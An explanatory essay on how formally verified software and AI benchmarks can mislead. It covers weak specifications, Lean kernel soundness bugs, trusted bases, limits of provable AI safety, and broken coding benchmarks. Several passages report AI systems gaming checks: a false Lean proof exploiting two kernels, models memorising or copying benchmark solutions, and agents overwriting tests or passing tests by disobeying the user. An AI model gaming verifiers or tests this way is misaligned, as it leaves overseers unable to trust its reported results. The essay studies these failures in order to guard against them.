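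The method has exposed weaknesses in serious systems such as IronFleet, a verified distributed system in which several computers cooperate on one service. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification did not require this. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers led by Pedro Fonseca switched off the code that removes duplicates, and the system still verified.

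*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates the method. The tool makes small changes to a Dafny program, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a statement, and tries to verify each changed program, called a mutant. It produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and on average a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. One weak specification the researchers found had the same omission as GPT-4's specification for the elements two arrays share, so a mutant that always returned an empty list still verified.

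A surviving mutant is only a hint that a specification is weak, because some changes don't affect what a program does. One person reviewed 284 survivors in eight hours. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were unclear.

Silva and colleagues removed most of this manual work by running each surviving mutant. Write $P(x)$ for the precondition on an input $x$, $Q(x, y)$ for the postcondition on that input and an output $y$, and

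$$A(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}$$

for the set of outputs that the specification accepts. They call a specification *strong* if $A(x)$ has exactly one member for every valid input, and *weak* if it has more than one for some valid input.

Two programs that both verify but give different outputs for the same input are enough to prove that a specification is weak. One example is a routine that counts how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the correct answer is 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies, because the postcondition, like the faulty definition of a maximum, sets only a lower bound on the result, in this case 0.

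To prove that a specification is strong, their tool has Dafny show that any two acceptable outputs for the same input are equal:

$$P(x) \wedge Q(x, y) \wedge Q(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; y = y'.$$

They applied these definitions to 3,910 verified routines from two benchmarks and found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones. The benchmarks came with their own labels, which were often wrong. An AI-driven process had labelled one benchmark, and 252 of the 359 specifications it marked "strong" in single-routine files (70.2%) were weak. People had labelled the other by hand and marked 19 weak specifications as strong.

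The crudest mutant was the most useful. It replaces the whole routine with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this change alone exposed 68.7% of them, though it produced only 0.6% of the mutants from the full set of changes. Anyone with a verified program can try it by hand in a few minutes.

A weak specification is sometimes the right one. A user who asks for any route between two towns doesn't mind which one the program returns, so the specification should accept them all. As with TiCoder, the user can look at the second program's output and decide whether it is acceptable.

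Testing a specification's precondition and postcondition separately is more useful for repairing it than measuring the share of mutants it catches, because separate tests show which of the two needs changing and in which direction. Misu and colleagues describe a routine that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. An AI-written specification for it had two faults. Its precondition excluded valid characters such as "+", and its postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". The specification caught 36% of the mutants. Removing the faulty precondition fixed one of the two faults but raised the score only to 39%.

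### Specifications that exclude the right program

A specification can be strong and still be wrong. Suppose the user wants the largest number in a list, but the specification describes the smallest. Only one output is acceptable for each list, so a program that returns the smallest number verifies and every mutant that returns anything else fails. Silva and colleagues found a real case in the hand-labelled benchmark, where the specification allowed only one behaviour, but not the one in the task description.

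AI models can produce such specifications when they work from faulty code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), some models wrote specifications from both a requirement and an incorrect program, and the incorrect program sometimes passed verification. The faulty code had misled the model in over half of these cases for every model, and in 82% for GPT-5.5. In the rest, the specification was too weak. A specification copied from a bug may catch every mutant, because each change to the program moves its behavior away from the bug.

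A known correct output would expose the mistake. Carefully comparing the specification with the original request would also expose it, but a reader who has just seen the request may see what they expect in the specification.

### Translating the specification back into English

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, split the comparison between two AI models. The first reads only the formal specification, not the request, and describes in English what the specification guarantees. The second reads the request and this description, and decides whether they mean the same thing.

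One request in their tests was to remove the front element from an array $a$ and return the rest. The specification required the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which in Dafny contains everything except the last element. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one". The second compared this with "removes the front element" and found the mistake immediately. A reader who expects the front element to be removed could easily mistake the formula for the correct one, because it also removes one element, but from the wrong end.

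To measure the effect, they assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In some pairs, they or earlier researchers had changed the meaning of one side. In about a third, they rewrote the formal statement without changing its meaning, for example by adding "and true", so a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits.

For each method, the table gives the average of two percentages: the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. Guessing would score 50.

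| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Because claimcheck's judge also has the list, the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the gain is 4 to 6 points.

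Amster and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the first model doesn't see the request. When they showed it the request, the share of unfaithful statements that the final judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, while the judge accepted at least as many of the faithful ones. This is consistent with the description drifting towards the request and hiding the mismatch. Showing the second model the formal statement along with the description also lowered the score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

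The average does not show that, in Lean, claimcheck missed more of the unfaithful statements than a single model with the list did (11.6% compared with 4.1%), though it wrongly rejected fewer of the faithful ones (about 13% compared with about 30%). Claimcheck is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms. If missing a mistake would be serious, it makes sense to use both methods and have a person review anything either one rejects.

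Claimcheck also helps stronger judges less. Amster and colleagues tried several judges with a version of claimcheck that lets the judge see the formal statement. With the weakest judge, it scored up to 27 points higher than a single model without the list. With the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it came within a point of a single model with the list in every language. An earlier study they cite, on Lean statements written by AI models, found that translating back did worse than asking one model directly. The statements in Amster and colleagues' benchmark are short, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the unfaithful ones are the opposite of the original, which is easy to spot. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a specification many pages long.

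The rule applies to human reviewers too. Asking a colleague "Does this contract say that the routine removes the first element?" gives away the expected answer, so it is better to ask "What does this contract guarantee?" first.

### An encoder that worked at one size

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The verifier, GNATprove, split the work into 49,280 proof obligations, each a separate fact to establish, and proved them all, but the collection still contained defects.

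One mistake was in a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. The agent swapped two of the values used to calculate the session keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange between the two computers, which doesn't depend on the order of those values. The mistake showed up when the program connected to OpenSSH, a separate and widely used implementation, and the first encrypted message came out wrong.

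Another was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. It packs a message into a grid of 64 numbers. The message is 128, 192 or 256 bits long, depending on the version, so each number has to hold two, three or four bits. The agent's encoding routine always packed two, which is correct only for the smallest version.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but more precisely, the specification did not cover the encoding at all. For FrodoKEM, GNATprove had shown only that the code never fails while running, for example by reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. Replacing the encoder with one that returns only zeros would probably have revealed this gap, because such a routine has little opportunity to fail and so would probably have passed too. The test would not have revealed the encoder's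 actual mistake.

Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results, found the mistake, but only at the larger sizes. At the smallest size, the program passed these tests too. More tests at that size would have made the program look more reliable without exposing the mistake.

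## Checking the checker and the assumptions behind the proof

A proof's *trusted base* is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for its conclusion to hold. For a verified program, this usually includes the checker, the unverified code around the program, and a description of the environment it will run in, all three of which have failed in real projects.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

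The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a starting number that fails.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The file had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The fault was therefore in the checkers, and the status of the conjecture had not changed.

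The two checkers had different bugs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel skipped a check when handling a complicated kind of data type. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, and the false disproof was built to exploit both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the latest version fixed it, but the disproof passed a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

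Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The release notice, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), tells people who check proofs from untrusted sources to update nanoda as well as Lean. The disproof did little harm. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar used it to help launch a company whose checker has been verified, and anyone who reviewed the file could tell that the disproof was a cheat.

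### What AI models found when they looked for more

De Moura said of the bug, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026). Earlier that month, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, had found another kernel bug that could also make Lean accept a proof of anything, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed five fixes for bugs that could let a false proof through, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz file. Two of these bugs affected people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, without a second kernel.

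By September, Selsam and OpenAI's models had found three more ways to get Lean to accept a false proof, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Nanoda accepted one of these false proofs too. Another relied on a flaw in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, rather than in the kernel's logic, and it worked only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The same release requires a newer version of the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because older versions can give wrong results in rare cases.

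These bugs matter a good deal to someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted. They matter much less to someone checking their own honest work, because the September bugs need deliberately constructed input, which ordinary Lean source code does not produce.

A false proof can also look checked without getting past the kernel's logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with Lean's check marks beside them, so the theorem looked verified on screen. The cause was a bug in how Lean cuts up text, which the security firm found while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

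Verification tools other than Lean also have defects. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers and found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Several program verifiers rely on one of those solvers, z3. They use it to check whether any input could break a program, so if z3 wrongly reports that none could, the result can be a false proof that the program is correct.

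### Small kernels and second kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean makes this problem more likely by putting too much in its kernel. He argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that a system such as HOL Light assumes a few basic principles and constructs everything else from them, including recursive functions and complicated data types. A mistake in one of those constructions can make the construction fail but can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks each step. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. Paulson says a number of bugs in Rocq had a similar origin, and he acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs too.

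Lean's history gives him some support. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a bug of this kind in the kernel of Lean 3. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, which introduced some bugs. The comparison favors Lean 3, because nobody had today's AI models to search it for bugs.

Paulson also wrote, in a piece published on 30 July, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases, saying that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found by then.

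How much a second checker helps depends on how the false proof came about. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and that they err independently. An honest author who makes a mistake will get it past both about once in a million times. A producer that keeps generating flawed proofs until one passes will succeed within $N$ attempts with probability

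$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N,$$

which is about 63% for a million attempts. If the producer can find each checker's weakness separately and then combine the two, as in the Collatz file, it needs only about a thousand attempts per checker. A second checker is therefore very good protection against accidents and weaker protection against a search. It also helps less if it copies the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro's paper describes, shared the official kernel's Collatz bug because its handling of these data types is a port of the official code.

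AI companies may be running such a search without meaning to. A company that trains a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for any flaw it finds in Lean. Max and Thomas, who wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, have bet 256 dollars on whether this will fool people. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined it.

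Both expect AI systems to find more bugs and to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean's extensions for a living, is betting that the community will notice. He points out that experts can safely inspect a proof's exported data file in many ways. The malformed data type in the Collatz file, for instance, gives an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean source. He worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since AI models can now easily produce 100 million lines.

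### A checker with a proof of its own

Another defence is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are mathematical objects for which everything in the collection is true. A collection containing a proof of "False" has no model, so con-leche could not accept it.

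The official kernel checked that proof, so the proof about con-leche might be wrong if the kernel has a bug and the proof takes advantage of it. The known bugs are very unlikely to be triggered by accident. Since an AI model wrote the proof, it would still make sense to check it with a kernel that isn't built on Lean's code.

Con-leche's proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to make both programs accept an invalid proof. Anyone can run five kernels on their own project with one command: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and a hardened version of the official kernel. De Moura warns that the current method does not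 scale to the largest projects. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

Lean's kernels implement a logic called *type theory*, in which every object has a type, such as "whole number" or "function", and an expression that mixes types wrongly counts as a grammatical error. Most mathematicians learned to build on set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them by citing Benjamin Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate set theory into a type theory close to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms, which say that certain very large infinite sets exist. Con-leche's proof likewise assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot avoid some assumption of this kind unless Lean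 is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematicians worry about this assumption, and it belongs at the bottom of a list of concerns.

### What counts as verified code

In a working product, verified code is usually surrounded by unverified code. In February 2026 this led to a public dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits such software, had drawn attention to six vulnerabilities, five of which it had found itself, in libcrux and two related libraries. In one, a message counter could silently return to zero, which undermines the encryption. Another let a single malformed message crash the program.

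The developers replied, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." They attributed one vulnerability to a fallback routine for certain processors and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* quotes this reply and objects that it does not mention the other four vulnerabilities, including the two most serious. The firm then examined the verified code and reported three faults in it.

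Two are in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM stores numbers in a compressed form. To recover a number from its compressed form $y$, which has $d$ bits, the standard calculates

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The specification adds 1664 where the standard adds $2^{d-1}$. For $d = 4$ and $y = 1$ it gives 312, and the right answer is 208. Symbolic Software says the two formulas disagree on every input for each size that it lists. That is not quite true, because for $d = 11$ they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. But the specification is certainly wrong. The second fault is a missing conversion in the specification of encryption. In both cases the code that people run is right and the specification is wrong, so neither fault endangers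 anybody's messages.

The third fault is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, all fit in a single bit. No sound checker would accept a proof of this, but by default the library's build system accepts the proofs in its slowest modules, including this one, without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the checking on. The library's status page nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

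Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and its account of the other side should be read with that in mind. The developers' sentence could be literally true, since the firm did not show that code with a fully checked proof gives a wrong answer. The complaint about the status page is more important, because users have little else to rely on. A user can quickly test whether a build checks a module's proofs by adding an obviously false lemma, such as 0 = 1, to the module and running the build. If the build still succeeds, the proofs in that module are not being checked.

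### Bugs around lean-zip and three distributed systems

Claude's Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, also had bugs outside its proofs. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, 2026) describes a 156-byte ZIP file that lists an enormous size for its contents and makes Lean's runtime write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take over a program. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so it could affect other Lean programs that read files. The second bug was in lean-zip's code for reading archive headers, which nobody had verified. A crafted file could make it run out of memory and crash.

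Readers argued about whether these count as bugs in a verified program. In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (posted by bumbledraven), several complained that the title suggested a flaw in the proof. The article's author answered that users run the whole program, and that someone whose money is stolen will not be consoled to hear that the fault was in the runtime. Both points are fair. The theorem about compression still holds, so the next bug is unlikely to be in the hardest part of the program, but it does not establish that the program is safe to use on files from strangers.

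The same pattern appears in a study from 2017, when people still wrote such proofs by hand. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
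| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

One of the 11 was in Chapar, whose proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, which real networks sometimes do. One of the three in specifications was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the three teams had verified, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The proofs had worked, and the remaining bugs were in the parts around them, such as the assumptions and specifications, so testers can start there. A tool that the researchers built to test these parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

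A proof that a checker is correct can leave out something as small as the line of code that reports the result. Philipp's agents had verified a checker that ends by printing either "verified" or a rejection. When they deliberately swapped the two endings, the altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. They then extended the proof to cover that last step.

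### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

Sometimes the code does what the proof says, and the problem lies in what the proof assumes about the world. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two sides exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved, in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, that the key stays secret and that each side knows it is talking to the other.

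Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption anyway, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard lets the network resend the third message. When many devices received it again, they reinstalled the same key and restarted its counter. A nearby attacker could cause this deliberately.

The counter matters because the encryption combines each message with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter. If the counter restarts, two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ use the same stream $s$. Adding the two encrypted messages bit by bit, without carrying, removes the stream:

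$$(m_1 + s) + (m_2 + s) = m_1 + m_2.$$

Someone who knows or can guess one message can then read the other, without ever learning the key.

The theorem from 2005 is still true. The key stays secret, and the attacker doesn't impersonate anyone. But the proof's model of the handshake ended with an agreed key, before a device installs that key and starts to use it. Even a perfect checker would have accepted this proof, and testing the specification against wrong outputs would not have helped, because the model could not represent a device installing a key twice.

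Manufacturers fixed their devices to install each key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a much more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks. Researchers knew to add the missing behavior to the model only after someone had found it in real devices.

### Can a proof cover an AI system that acts in the world?

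Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known proposal, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

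A guarantee of this form depends on how good the world model is, and a simple inequality shows how much. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proved limit on the probability of harm in the model. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between the probability that the model gives an event and its real probability. Then

$$P(\text{harm in the real world}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

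If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but the model's error $\delta$ may be as large as one percentage point, the real risk could be slightly above 1%. Reducing that figure noticeably would take a better model rather than a stronger proof, and we can't measure $\delta$ with any proof inside the model.

Andrew Dickson made this side of the problem his main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, while models of physical systems are approximations that hold for a limited time. The dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system helping to create a new disease, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough either. He added that anyone checking a proof about a physical machine would also have to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting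 it. He doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time.

Defenders of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply, accept that the guarantees hold only relative to a model. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants also rely on models, and the defenders think explicit assumptions that other people can challenge are better than none. A model can also allow for a wide range of behavior without predicting everything, so that the proof holds as long as the real world stays within that range. In a narrow field, such as balancing a power grid, it may be enough to verify the actions an AI system proposes without verifying the system itself.

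The wide range deals well with imprecise measurements, because it no longer matters where in the range the truth lies. It helps less with the Wi-Fi problem. That proof left out the possibility that a device installs a key twice, rather than underestimating how often it happens, and a range leaves it out too unless somebody thinks of it.

Progress since 2024 has made only part of Dickson's argument out of date. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years, while Anthropic's AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So the effort of proving things is no longer the main obstacle. But Fermat's Last Theorem needs no measurements, and faster proofs don't show how a virus behaves in a human body.

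The case for such proofs therefore looks good where people have designed both the system and its surroundings, as with a computer chip or a controller with a limited set of commands. It looks poor for an AI system that talks to people or designs organisms, because nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm. *Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, which supports several plans to use formal methods for AI safety, adds that if safety is going to rest on proofs, the checkers must withstand an AI system that is trying to fool them.

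### Writing down a trusted base

Philipp's agents attach a "trust manifest" to everything they verify. It lists every unproved assumption in a proof, every unverified piece of code that reads input or prints results, and every tool whose output nobody checks, with a reason for trusting each one. A program compares the list of unproved assumptions with the code and reports an error if they differ, so an agent can't add one without listing it. Philipp also had the system attacked. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools enforcing the rules around them failed in six places, which he then repaired.

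A shorter list is enough for most purposes. The table shows what to write down, with lean-zip as an example.

| What to write down | For lean-zip |
|---|---|
| The exact theorem, with its conditions | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original, if the data is smaller than one gibibyte |
| What users may expect that the theorem does not promise | That the program never crashes or runs out of memory |
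| The checker, its version, and any second checker | Lean's kernel; say whether nanoda or con-leche also ran, and which versions |
| Steps that the checker accepted without proof | Any axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and any proofs that the build skips |
| Unverified code that handles input or output | The part that reads archive headers |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | Lean's compiler and runtime, including the routine that reads files |
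| Assumptions about the world | Nobody feeds it larger files; the disk and memory return what the program stored |
| Who last ran the check, and on what machine | Someone other than the author, starting from a clean copy |

The second row is the easiest to forget, because it appears in neither the code nor the proof. Someone who uses the program can often fill it in better than the person who verified it. For the fourth row, *Type Checking in Lean 4* (ammkrn) explains the kernel and the assumptions behind trusting Lean. Each entry should also include a test that could show it to be wrong. For the archive reader, that means running it on thousands of damaged files, and for the size limit, looking up the largest file the organisation has ever had to back up.

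## Comparing test scores with the work they stand for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scoring rule is a specification, so a high score shows that an AI model often satisfies the rule, which may not be the same as doing the work the benchmark stands for.

In *SWE-bench*, a widely used programming benchmark, each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Two groups of tests, hidden from the model, are then run on the patched code. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that what worked before still works. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want readable code that follows the project's conventions.

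### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. (A "PR" is a pull request, or proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.) The study covers 95 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers rejected most of the patches that had passed the tests. Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's standards, but some broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

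The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted 68% of these, although the projects had merged all 47. Reviewers evidently differ, or their standards have changed, so some of the rejected AI patches might have passed with another reviewer.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, estimated how much work a passing patch leaves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects outside SWE-bench and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including the four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and one had a fault in its main function. The passing patches still had some value, because the reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one, while the original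 tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

In both studies the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in either study dates from 2025, so today's models may well satisfy maintainers more often.

### Turning a pass rate into a success rate

Let $p$ be the share of patches that pass the tests, $q$ the share of passing patches that maintainers accept, and $r$ the share of failing patches that they would accept anyway. The share that maintainers accept overall is

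$$pq + (1-p)\,r.$$

In METR's 2026 study, five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts produced passing patches, so the pass rate $p$ is about 56%. (METR excluded a few corrupted files, which changes this slightly.) On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate, counting failing patches as rejected. Maintainers therefore accepted about 21% of all patches, so $q$, the share of passing patches that they accepted, is about 21/56, or 38%.

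The maintainers also looked at some failing patches, on 27 tasks, and found a valid one for only one task. Setting $r$ at 1/27 adds

$$0.44 \times 0.037 \approx 0.016,$$

which raises the result from 21% to just under 23%.

METR makes a larger adjustment for the reviewers' strictness by dividing by the 68% of human patches they accepted. This raises 21% to about 31%, which is still far below 56%. The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and the 68% comes from only 47 patches. The lower figure estimates the share of these patches that these reviewers would accept, and the higher one compares the models with people.

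The 38% applies to these models and projects. A newer model may write tidier code, so multiplying its test score by 38% would give a number that looks precise but has little evidence to support it.

### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also fail patches that are correct. SWE-bench Verified, the version METR used, was supposed to prevent this: engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of those 500, all of them tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

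In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original solution that a correct patch didn't need. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a patch that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single problem, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

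Even if every task OpenAI did not audit is sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Small improvements near that level are weak evidence of better programming ability.

Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added this parameter. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended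 a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Engineers had judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. Another audit, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

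The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, which makes passing easier. About 25% had other faults, most of which make an honest pass harder. If a model could pass none of these on its merits, the highest score it could earn on merit would be about 75%. Models presumably passed some of them by guessing an unstated requirement or finding the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

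### Points for doing nothing

Benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, often score the state an agent leaves behind. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten of these benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One is τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse, so the scoring rule counts the task as a success if the booking database stays the same.

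In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes these by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks scored 35%.

The 35% is hard to interpret even without that comparison. All of the agent's passes could be on impossible tasks, which would mean it served none of the customers whose requests it could have met. Or they could all be on possible tasks, which would mean it served 35/62, or 56%, of those customers. Reporting the pass rates for the two kinds of task separately would show the actual share.

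Zhu and colleagues found scoring flaws in seven of the ten benchmarks and task flaws in seven. In SWE-Lancer, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%. Other errors lowered scores. In OSWorld's web-browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which reduced one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

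Running a do-nothing agent before any real one takes little time. It serves the same purpose as the altered program that always returns a default value, which exposed more weak specifications than any other change. If the do-nothing agent scores above zero, readers need to know which tasks it passed.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Agents sometimes pass tests by disobeying the user. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they conflict with the written task. In one task, a function must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is 2 (the numbers 12 and 18), but the altered test requires the answer 3.

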